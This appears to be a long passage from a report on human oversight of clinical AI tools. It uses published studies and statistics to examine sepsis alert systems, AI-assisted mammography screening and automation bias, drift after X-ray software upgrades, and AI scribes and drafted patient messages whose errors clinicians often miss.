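COMPOSER has run in two emergency departments since December 2022. Every hour it estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis within four hours. When a nurse opens the record of a patient whose risk is above the threshold, an alert appears with the main reasons for the score. The nurse can reply that no infection is suspected, that treatment is already in progress, or that they will notify the doctor immediately. Boussina and colleagues report that nurses chose to notify the doctor in about 55% of cases and closed only 5.9% of alerts without an answer. The team chose to alert nurses because they open records often, whereas an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and not open the right record for some time.

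TREWS, a system from Johns Hopkins University, prompts the doctor or another clinician who can prescribe to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrives. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of 31,591 alerts at five hospitals, but only 53% within an hour. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. After feedback from clinicians, the developers made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. Alerts therefore come somewhat later, but clinicians have something to verify at the bedside.

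The main strength of alerting the treating clinician is that they can look at the patient and notice things the record doesn't contain. The weakness is that no one is responsible for the whole list of alerts. If a ward is busy, an alert can go unseen until someone opens the record. Staff can also stop responding to alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, cites one large health system whose staff acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023.

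### A nurse who watches the whole department

Duke had already tried sending alerts to frontline staff, which caused alert fatigue without improving outcomes. For Sepsis Watch, which went live in November 2018, it chose nurses from the rapid-response team instead. These nurses are experienced in critical care and normally help with deteriorating patients anywhere in the hospital. One nurse carried the tablet for each 12-hour shift alongside other duties.

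The tablet showed every adult in the emergency department as a coloured card. Black meant the patient already met the criteria for sepsis, and red, orange and yellow meant high, medium and low risk. For each black or red card, the nurse read the patient's record, telephoned the senior emergency doctor and asked whether the doctor suspected sepsis. If the doctor agreed, the nurse moved the patient to a treatment list, checked off the three-hour and six-hour items, and called again about anything missing. During the pilot, Duke changed the procedure so that the nurse called the patient's own nurse about overdue treatment, because messages through the nurse in charge of intake had not worked as well.

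The nurse had no authority to diagnose sepsis or order treatment, and no patient could enter the treatment list without the doctor's confirmation. The doctor was a human in the loop for treatment, and the nurse made sure that the doctor made a decision. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that it would be wrong to argue with a doctor who had seen the patient when the nurse had seen only a screen. Such deference is reasonable in a single disagreement, but it meant the nurse couldn't correct a doctor who dismissed the nurse's calls too quickly.

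In the interviews, eight nurses and seven doctors described other problems. Doctors found the calls disruptive, especially when they contained nothing new, but said they were more likely to ignore a pop-up. Nurses sometimes waited an hour or two to reach a doctor who was busy with an emergency. Some nurses delayed a call until more results arrived, because they felt uncomfortable raising an alarm with so little information. That delay reduces the benefit of an early prediction. Duke later stopped requiring calls about patients whose doctors had clearly ruled out sepsis or begun treatment.

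Doctors sometimes asked why the model had flagged a patient, and the nurses could not tell them. Duke had accepted a less interpretable model for better performance. Its team had also worked with regulatory officials so that Sepsis Watch would count as decision support rather than a diagnostic device. That classification is hard to reconcile with the FDA's fourth condition, because doctors could check the patient's data, but neither they nor the nurses could review how the model had weighed it.

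### The load on the overseer

The workload from COMPOSER's alerts depends on who oversees them. The system produced 235 alerts a month across the two departments, or 1.65 per nurse. In earlier tests at the same sensitivity, its positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) was 20.1%. If that held in live use, about 47 alerts a month were correct and 188 were false. If each alert takes ten minutes, including the time to read the record and speak to the doctor, handling them all would take one overseer about 39 hours a month, while sharing them among the nurses would take each nurse an average of 16.5 minutes.

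| | Alerts spread across all the nurses | Same alerts sent to one nurse per 12-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts for each nurse | 1.65 a month | 3.9 a shift |
| Time for each nurse | 17 minutes a month | 39 minutes a shift |
| True cases for each nurse | One every three months | 0.8 a shift |
| Time per true case | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |

The total work is the same, and spending 50 minutes to find a patient with sepsis seems worthwhile if the doctor hadn't already noticed. But a nurse who sees one correct alert every three months will struggle to learn which alerts to take seriously, while a dedicated nurse sees almost one a shift and gets used to talking to the doctors. The role involves only 39 minutes of work, so a hospital could add it to an existing job, as Duke did.

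Some hours are busier than the average, however. Wong and colleagues found that alerts cluster soon after patients arrive, so a crowded evening could produce several at once. Duke set its alert threshold partly by staff capacity and agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. At ten minutes each, four alerts would take 40 minutes of the hour, which the nurse could not sustain for long alongside other patients. The actual average was much lower, about 21 patients a day, including the 14 who already met the criteria for sepsis.

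### Whether patients do better

The best-known outcome study of TREWS, by Adams and colleagues (2022), compared sepsis patients by how quickly a clinician confirmed the alert. After adjustment for how ill patients were, those whose alert was confirmed within three hours had an in-hospital death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than those whose alert was confirmed later or never. The patients with earlier confirmation also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

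This observational study compared patients who all had alerts, so it can't show what would have happened without TREWS. Patients weren't randomly assigned to quick or slow confirmation. Doctors probably confirm typical cases faster than confusing ones, and confusing cases may do worse for other reasons. A crowded night could delay both confirmation and the rest of a patient's care. The adjustment covers only what staff recorded. The bias could also run the other way if doctors respond fastest to the patients who look most ill. The study does suggest that an alert has little benefit until somebody acts on it.

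Boussina and colleagues evaluated COMPOSER by comparing outcomes before and after its launch among 6,217 patients with sepsis. In-hospital mortality was 10.3% in the 705 days before launch and 9.5% in the 145 days after it. A statistical model that adjusted for season, illness and other factors predicted that mortality would have been 11.4% without the alerts, so the team estimated a reduction of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives saved. More than half of that reduction comes from the predicted rise in mortality. The study had no comparison group over the same months, and only one of the two hospitals showed a significant fall in deaths.

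The figure of 22 lives saved is also hard to reconcile with the number of alerts. At 235 a month, there would have been about 1,120 alerts over 145 days. If 20% were correct, they covered about 225 patients with sepsis, of whom roughly 26 would have died at the predicted rate. The alerts are unlikely to have saved 22 of those 26. The alerts may have been more accurate in live use than in testing, or the patients may have been sicker than average. The project may also have made staff more watchful for sepsis in general, as the team suggests, or something unrelated may have changed.

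An alert can also affect who counts as having sepsis. If it prompts more cultures and antibiotics, more patients with mild infections may meet the definition, which would lower average mortality among sepsis patients even if nobody's care improved. The San Diego departments recorded about 7.2 patients with sepsis a day before launch and 7.9 after it. Winter could explain the increase, and the patients' median severity was the same in both periods, which counts against the idea that milder cases were being included. The study did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics after a false alert.

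The evidence that Sepsis Watch improves outcomes is weaker. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a 2025 review, reports that the system improved completion of the sepsis bundle, but the percentages quoted in the review are Duke's figures from before the launch. Sendak and colleagues described how the hospital introduced the system and left its effect on patients to a later study.

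### The tools in 2025 and 2026

Epic released the second version of its model in 2022, which uses a different method and can be adjusted to each hospital's own data. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. It performed better than the original at every site. When it correctly identified sepsis, its alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians had recognised it, depending on the site. The criticism that Epic's alerts arrive too late therefore applies less to the new model. However, staff were already seeing its alerts, which may have inflated its measured accuracy.

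The results also show why hospitals can't copy each other's settings. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Michigan would miss many more patients at Emory's threshold.

False alerts remain common, and their number depends on how researchers count them. If they count each patient once, 13% to 26% of patients with an alert had sepsis. If they count every score above the threshold as an alert, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. At ten minutes each, that is three and a half to six hours of work per case. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the total considerably but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) points out that many studies evaluate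 only at the patient level, and a hospital that plans its staffing from those figures could badly underestimate the work.

Randomised evidence is still scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies measured real-world outcomes. One was a Thai trial that randomised clusters of patients to an AI alert or usual care. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it. The trial is better evidence that alerts speed up treatment than a before-and-after study would be, but faster antibiotics don't prove that fewer patients died.

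The Sepsis ImmunoScore, a newer system authorised by the FDA, gives the overseer one of four risk levels for each patient. In *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*, no patients at the lowest level died in hospital in the external test, compared with 18.2% at the highest, so a hospital could reserve telephone calls for the top level. In the study described by Cheng (2026) in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, software that detects general deterioration, not only sepsis, summoned the rapid-response team automatically. The team came more often and fewer inpatients died, though this too is an association. Summoning the team is delegated to the software, but clinicians still decide on treatment when they arrive.

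### Where to draw the loop and whom to appoint

For sepsis, the loop should start when somebody takes the measurement and end when the patient receives antibiotics or a doctor records a reason not to give them. The point of intervention is the doctor's decision after the alert.

The evidence favours two overseers with different jobs. The treating doctor is suited to deciding whether the patient has sepsis, and a nurse like Duke's to making sure every alert gets an answer and every order is carried out. The nurse needs more authority than Duke gave, and should be able to call a second doctor if the first doesn't answer within, say, 20 minutes or dismisses a patient who is clearly getting worse. The hospital should set the alert threshold using its own data and the number of alerts the nurse can handle in the busiest hour. It should also tell both overseers afterwards which patients had sepsis,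 as several of Duke's emergency doctors requested.

Neither overseer can catch a patient for whom the model raises no alert. In the formula for errors that reach patients, r is zero for those cases, however careful the staff are. One of Duke's emergency doctors remembered at least two patients who went to intensive care without a call from Sepsis Watch. A hospital can find such cases only by reviewing them afterwards. Each month, somebody should list the patients whom doctors treated for sepsis and check which had no alert, or had one only after the doctor had ordered antibiotics. A late alert would count as a success in many accuracy statistics, but it didn't help the patient. The list will still omit people whom nobody treated for sepsis, so the reviewers should also examine a sample of deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care.

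## AI in breast cancer screening

Breast screening services mostly use AI to reduce the number of mammograms (X-rays of the breast) that radiologists have to read, whereas a sepsis model adds work because staff have to answer its alerts. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read every woman's mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which the second reader found an extra 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women screened. Lång and colleagues' own programme in southern Sweden finds about five per 1,000, so the second reader is useful, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. Nearly all mammograms are normal, and at 50 an hour, the speed Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would come across about one cancer every four hours.

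### From the X-ray machine to the recall letter

A radiographer takes two views of each breast, and software inside the X-ray machine turns the raw signal into images, which go to an archive. In a programme with AI, the archive sends the images to the AI system, which returns a risk score for the whole examination and may mark suspicious spots. The archive then puts the examination on a worklist for one or two radiologists. If a radiologist is unsure, two radiologists review the images together in a consensus meeting. The woman then gets either a normal result or a recall for further images and perhaps a biopsy.

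Programmes can place the AI at different points in this chain. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had picked it out. The AI can only add human attention in that design, but when its score decides the worklist, it can also reduce that attention before anyone has looked at the scan.

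### One reader or two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested using AI scores to decide how many radiologists read each scan. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, Transpara, a system from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read scans scored 10. The AI gave no score for 368 scans (0.7%), which got the standard double reading. This is a good default because a software failure then adds reading time without reducing the checking.

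The radiologists could see the score from the start. They read each scan without the AI's marks, then switched on any marks it had made. For the 1% of scans with the highest risk, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously false. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read.

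| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first five rows come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Screening found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

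The last row shows the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a normal screening result and before the next screening round, so they show what screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate with double reading (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading as no worse if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The confidence interval's upper limit, an 18% increase, is just inside that margin. The trial therefore rules out a large increase in missed cancers but doesn't show a decrease.

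Gommers and colleagues also found higher sensitivity with AI, 80.5% against 73.8%. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval, that screening found. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Apart from chance, the other 65 or so must be cancers that would have turned up at a later screening round or would never have caused harm. Screening is meant to find the first kind early, but finding the second kind leads to unnecessary treatment. The evidence on which kind predominates is mixed. Low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the usual concern for unnecessary treatment, did not increase, but invasive cancers of the least aggressive grade rose from 67 to 100. Results from the next screening rounds should help settle the question.

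At least one person still read every scan in the AI group, so there was a human in the loop for every woman, and r stayed at 1 in the formula for errors that get through. The average number of readings per woman fell from about 2.1 to 1.2, because the second reader looked only at the 7% of scans with the highest scores and the few that had no score. MASAI therefore tested reallocating oversight, and it gives no direct evidence about scans that nobody reads.

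The radiologists also often overruled the AI, recalling only 39% of the 655 women in the highest-risk group despite the instruction. If the AI had recalled all of them by itself, there would probably have been many more false alarms.

### Why one reader with AI found more than two without

Lång and colleagues designed the trial to use a bias in radiologists, who tend to recall fewer women when they know a list contains few cancers and look harder when they know cancer is common on it. They expected this to reduce false alarms on low-risk scans and missed cancers on high-risk ones. In their 2023 interim analysis, they saw no sign of harmful automation bias because false positives had not increased. But a rise in false positives would only show that readers follow the AI when it wrongly suspects cancer. If readers relaxed too much over low scores, they would miss cancers that later appeared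 as interval cancers. The 2026 results were therefore the better test, and they were reassuring, at least for an AI that was working properly.

The benefit may depend on the setting. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study of 463,094 women, found that radiologists detected 17.6% more cancers when they used AI alongside double reading, but it did not randomise the women. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each scan, a Johns Hopkins team found no significant change in cancer detection or recall with an AI tool, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, an experiment with many more cancers than normal screening, AI support cut the time for double reading from 21 to 13 seconds per scan. It also made readers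 7% less sensitive and 28% more specific, so they missed more cancers but raised fewer false alarms.

Several programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, ScienceBlog reports, mainly because they lack staff.

### Letting the AI clear scans alone

MASAI's interim analysis of 80,033 women shows why some researchers want to go further. The times in the table assume 50 readings an hour and leave out consensus meetings.

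| AI score | Scans | Readers for each scan | Cancers found | Reading time per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 102 hours |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4 hours |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 33 minutes |

About three quarters of the scans produced 2.5% of the cancers. A radiologist who spends 100 hours to find one cancer could almost certainly do more good elsewhere, for example by reading difficult scans or seeing recalled women. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes a supporting early simulation in which the 60% of scans with the lowest scores could have gone unread without missing any cancer that screening had found.

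The newest evidence comes from a trial in Córdoba, Spain, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026). The trial included 31,301 women and ran between March 2022 and January 2024. The AI labelled low-risk scans normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. This strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found about 15% more cancers than ordinary double reading. The team concluded that it could be safe and effective.

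However, no woman in the trial depended on the AI alone. The researchers applied both strategies to the same women in parallel, so two radiologists also read every scan that the AI had cleared. This protected the women, but it means the trial can't compare interval cancers between groups as MASAI did. The overall increase in detection could also hide some cancers missed among the scans the AI cleared, because radiologists with AI support may have found many extra cancers among the scans they read. According to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, the AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers and 35% more cancers that had not yet invaded nearby tissue, which are the most likely to be treated unnecessarily.

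Six is also a minimum for the number of cancers in MASAI's lowest band, because the single reader knew that the score was low and may have looked less closely. In earlier studies of the same AI version, which Lång and colleagues cite, only 45% of interval cancers had the top score, so most of the cancers that screening missed had lower scores. Some of those would have been invisible on the scan to any human reader.

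A more practical difficulty is that an AI that clears scans from the image alone would miss the symptoms women report. The Swedish programme recalls a woman who reports a lump if her mammogram can't safely be called normal. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, 114 of the 440 recalls were for symptoms the women had reported. A programme using such an AI would therefore need to send every woman with symptoms to a radiologist, whatever her score.

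How far AI can be trusted also depends on how often women are screened. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes researchers who tested AI on its own and concluded that radiologists can probably trust its low-risk results, but the programme they studied screens women every year. Sweden screens most women every 18 months to two years and Britain every three years, which gives a missed cancer longer to grow. The researchers' results also give a reason not to let AI make recalls alone. Radiologists recalled 7.2% of women with ordinary mammograms, but the AI would have recalled 14% at its stricter threshold and 41.8% at the looser one.

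The law is also uncertain. Lång and colleagues regard the radiologist's final decision as a practical way to meet existing legal requirements. Under the GDPR, a normal result that no person has reviewed could count as a solely automated decision if it affects the woman significantly enough.

If a hospital let AI clear scans autonomously, having radiologists check a random sample afterwards would be almost useless for finding missed cancers. Radiologists reading a tenth of the 30,464 low-risk scans would spend 61 hours and expect to find 0.6 cancers. They would find none a little over half the time if the AI was working well, and still about 30% of the time if it had doubled its misses, so finding none would be weak evidence that the AI was working well. The programme would have to rely on tests with known cancers and on interval cancers, which take years to accumulate.

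On balance, the case for letting AI clear the lowest-risk scans without a human reading is good enough to justify a randomised trial with interval cancers as the main outcome. Until the results are available, a single quick human reading is reasonable given the remaining doubt, provided the reader would notice an error.

### Readers who follow a wrong rating

Experiments on this last point are discouraging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

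When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 20%, 25% and 46% respectively, so even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated and made far more errors than a real one would. Those errors gave readers more chances to become suspicious, so in this respect the experiment probably understates how much wrong suggestions mislead radiologists. However, the percentages don't apply to screening, because a radiologist can choose the wrong category on a scale without missing a cancer.

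Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham measured missed cancers directly by having ten readers examine 60 cases without AI and again, at least six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers' median sensitivity for cancers that the AI had missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras showed slightly fewer and shorter fixations on those scans when readers used the AI. But on cases that the AI wrongly flagged, readers with the AI were better at recognising that there was no cancer, perhaps because a mark gives them something specific to check and dismiss.

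If d in the formula falls from 0.71 to 0.39, a reader would miss 61 of every 100 cancers the AI missed, instead of 29. The sample was small and contained many more cancers than a normal list. Still, the finding matters for any programme with a single reader, because the cancers most likely to be missed are those with low AI scores and no AI marks, and no second reader sees those scans.

One common proposal, which researchers call cognitive forcing, is to make clinicians reach their own view before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that it can reduce over-reliance. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also helps when an AI malfunctions.

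The researchers asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, after telling them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Half the physicians saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, which was a further clue that something had gone wrong.

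Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the physicians who judged before seeing the AI's answers were right 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, and those who saw the AI's answers first were right 65% of the time. The initial answers of the group that judged first did not get worse over the experiment, so on balance these physicians changed right answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Only 12.5% of all participants mentioned the AI's decline unprompted, and 37.5% reported lower reliability when the researchers asked about changes.

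The result suggests that a hospital shouldn't rely only on having clinicians judge first, but it doesn't prove that judging first is harmful. Each group had 24 people, and 18 of the 48 people described as physicians were final-year medical students. The participants had no patient to examine and no other test results, and few AI systems fail so completely within an hour. Schlicker and colleagues think judging first may still help clinicians keep their diagnostic skills.

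In the first block, where the AI performed well, the AI alone was right 90% of the time and the physicians using it were right 81% of the time, so they replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. The same physicians also failed to restore accuracy when the AI performed poorly.

The radiologist is still the right overseer for an individual scan, but is badly placed to notice that the AI has changed. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to notice, because they can follow patterns across many cases. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the experiment, Neely (2026) proposes seeding known errors into the work and measuring how often reviewers catch them. A screening service could add old scans with confirmed cancers and low AI scores to the single-reader worklist, and remove them before any letters go out. If a reader catches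 35 of 50 cancers, the estimated detection rate is 70%, plus or minus about 13 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a reader who catches 70% of these cancers from one who catches 39%. The service would have to spread the 50 scans over thousands of normal ones, since readers who expect frequent cancers search more carefully.

### An upgrade to the X-ray machine

An AI system can also perform badly when nobody has changed it. Researchers in Aberdeen ran Mia, an AI system from the British company Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 past scans from a Scottish screening service. Nobody had previously evaluated Mia on the service's model of X-ray machine. At the developer's preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled.

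After the developer calculated a new threshold for the site, the researchers noticed that Mia's recall rate jumped at a different time for each of four machines. Using information stored with the images, they traced each jump to an upgrade of that machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia would have recalled 8% to 13% of women in a month before the upgrade and 24% to 39% afterwards. The first human reader's recall rate hardly changed, so the new images apparently looked much the same to a radiologist. The study was retrospective, so the jump harmed no patients.

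Using a separate threshold for each software version lowered Mia's recall rate to 13.0%, still above the first reader's 5.4%. Mia would have flagged 91% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 86% for the first reader.

In this case the scores rose, and a working clinic would soon have noticed that recalls had tripled. A fall in scores would be more dangerous because it would look like an improvement. Fewer scans would need two readers and the queue would shrink, but some scans showing cancer would have one reader instead of two, or none if the AI cleared scans alone.

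Later studies suggest that this wasn't limited to one product. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography AI ran on 9,266 live cases at 12 NHS sites without affecting care, the new data differed enough from the old that the threshold needed recalibration. Updating the AI has similar consequences. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, found that a newer version of one model improved on the older one, giving the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers rather than 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers with the top score did not rise. Under a rule like MASAI's, such an update also changes which women get a second reader.

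A hospital should therefore approve the X-ray machine, its software, the AI version, the threshold and the reading rule together, and reopen the approval if any of them changes. So the loop has to start at the X-ray machine, before the AI produces a score. For each woman, it ends with the recall decision, and the point of intervention is the radiologist's reading. Someone also has to monitor the whole programme, for example a physicist or senior radiologist with the authority to return one machine's scans to double reading on the same day.

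A service can reassess an approved AI after a machine upgrade without repeating a trial. It can upgrade one machine, return that machine's scans to double reading, and have the AI score them without using the scores in decisions. If the AI normally flags 10% of scans and the upgrade triples this rate, it should flag about 30 of the first 100 scans instead of 10, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance. A Scottish machine would have produced 100 scans in roughly ten days. Smaller shifts take much longer to detect. A change from 10% to 12% could easily go undetected in the first 1,000 scans, which would take about three months to collect.

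The flags don't show whether the AI still recognises cancers. Checking that requires cancer cases, which are rare. In Aberdeen, the scans taken after the upgrade included so few cancers that the researchers had to give the developer 35 extra cases to set a stable threshold. MASAI's researchers are storing their mammograms so that they can test new AI versions on them. Stored mammograms can't be used to test an update to the X-ray machine, because the old software has already processed them. Unless the service also keeps the raw signals, it has to wait for new cancers or borrow cases from another site that has already upgraded. The engineer who installs the machine's software may not know that the hospital uses AI, so the maintenance contract should require notice before every upgrade.

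## Visit notes and patient messages drafted by AI

Visit notes and replies to patients' messages are the two kinds of text that hospitals most often let generative AI draft, and a clinician's approval is the main safeguard for both. A radiologist can check an AI's score against the mammogram, but a doctor checking a drafted visit note has to compare it with a conversation that has already ended, sometimes after the doctor has seen several other patients.

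### From conversation to signature

An AI scribe captures the conversation through a microphone, often the one in the doctor's phone. Speech recognition turns the conversation into a transcript, and a language model turns that into a draft note with the patient's history, the examination, the diagnosis and the plan. The doctor edits the draft and signs it. The note then enters the EHR, where it supports the billing codes and informs the next clinician who sees the patient.

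Some errors in these drafts are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a Dutch-speaking clinic, describes a scribe that wrote the Dutch word for "plant care" instead of pantoprazole, a stomach drug. The same clinic once found advice to continue chemotherapy in a cardiology note, after a patient had talked about their cancer treatment. That advice looks like a real plan, so a hurried doctor could easily sign it. A commentator in *The Hospitalist* points out that a scribe also records only what people say aloud. If a doctor feels a lump and doesn't mention it, the lump won't be in the draft.

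When a patient writes to the clinic through its website or app, software sends the message to a language model, along with extracts from the patient's record such as medications and recent test results. The model drafts a reply, which the clinician can send, edit or replace with a new one.

Both chains have a human in the loop for every output, so r in the error formula is 1. The number of errors that get through then depends mostly on d, the chance that the clinician notices an error.

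### Doctors who missed planted errors

Biro and colleagues measured that chance for messages in a simulation published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. They gave 20 practising primary care doctors 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients, and four of the drafts contained a significant error. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft misspelt a drug's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

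At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor caught all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the drafts containing errors unedited. Only five doctors flagged the problem in the reply about the child. Even so, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

A doctor who noticed an error could fix it before sending, so a was close to 1 and d was at most 0.35. If 20 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, at least 13 wrong replies would reach patients even with a doctor reviewing every draft. This estimate is rough, because 7 doctors out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 18% to 57%. Doctors also know many of their real patients, which should help them notice errors. But 22% of the drafts in the simulation had a significant error, probably far more than in live use, and people tend to become less watchful when errors are rare.

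The figures also show that editing a draft doesn't prove the doctor caught its errors. If at least 65% of the doctors missed an error and at most 45% sent the draft unchanged, at least a fifth edited the draft but left the error in.

The two most dangerous drafts both gave routine advice about an emergency. A doctor who reads a fluent paragraph on stomach viruses may check whether the advice is right for a stomach virus and never ask whether the child has one. It would be safer for a nurse or doctor to decide how urgent a message is before any draft appears. The experiment with heart sounds suggests that judging first isn't enough protection by itself, but here a nurse or doctor who judged a message urgent could phone the patient instead of using a draft.

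### How often the notes are wrong

The measured error rate of AI scribes depends heavily on who looks for the errors and how. For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial scribes. AI models searched the notes for possible errors, and two models from different companies then tried to refute each one. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 doctors rated a sample of the drafts from their own visits. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses comments that doctors at another Californian hospital system chose to send about a scribe in everyday use.

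| | Who looked for errors | Notes or visits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | AI models with the full transcript | 565 | 31.3% had at least one verified error |
| Taylor | The doctor who saw the patient | 356 | 18% left something out, 11.5% had invented content, 5.3% had an error that risked serious harm |
| Dai and colleagues | Doctors who chose to comment | 50,123 | 0.93% drew a written comment |

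The scribes Fox and colleagues tested had no access to patient records, which in a hospital would often supply the patient's name and the date. Excluding invented identities and dates, 24.8% of the notes contained an error. Many of these errors concerned allergies and medication. Two of the products also recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note included an examination section describing the patient's rash.

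Fox and colleagues also tested how much their method affected the error count. Under their strict instruction, the AI reviewers had to reject a suspected error if they could defend doing so, and they upheld 9.3% of a sample of suspected errors. Under a lenient instruction, with everything else unchanged, they upheld 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. A hospital therefore learns little from comparing two vendors' error rates unless both vendors counted errors in the same way. Omission rates are more consistent. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at Davis, although the two studies used very different methods.

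The Davis figure for serious errors, 19 of 356 notes, is probably the most useful for planning oversight because it comes from doctors who had been in the room. But they were volunteers rating their own visits, and they may have forgotten some of what the scribe left out. The errors they rated most serious included a false statement that a patient had diabetes and an incorrect instruction to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

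Voluntary comments badly understate the number of errors in drafts. In the system that Dai and colleagues studied, 415 of 470 doctors never sent any comments, and one user wrote 151 of the 467 received. If the Davis rate applied there, about 2,700 drafts would have contained a serious error, but the team received only 390 comments about safety, many of them minor. Dai and colleagues point out that doctors may correct an error without reporting it.

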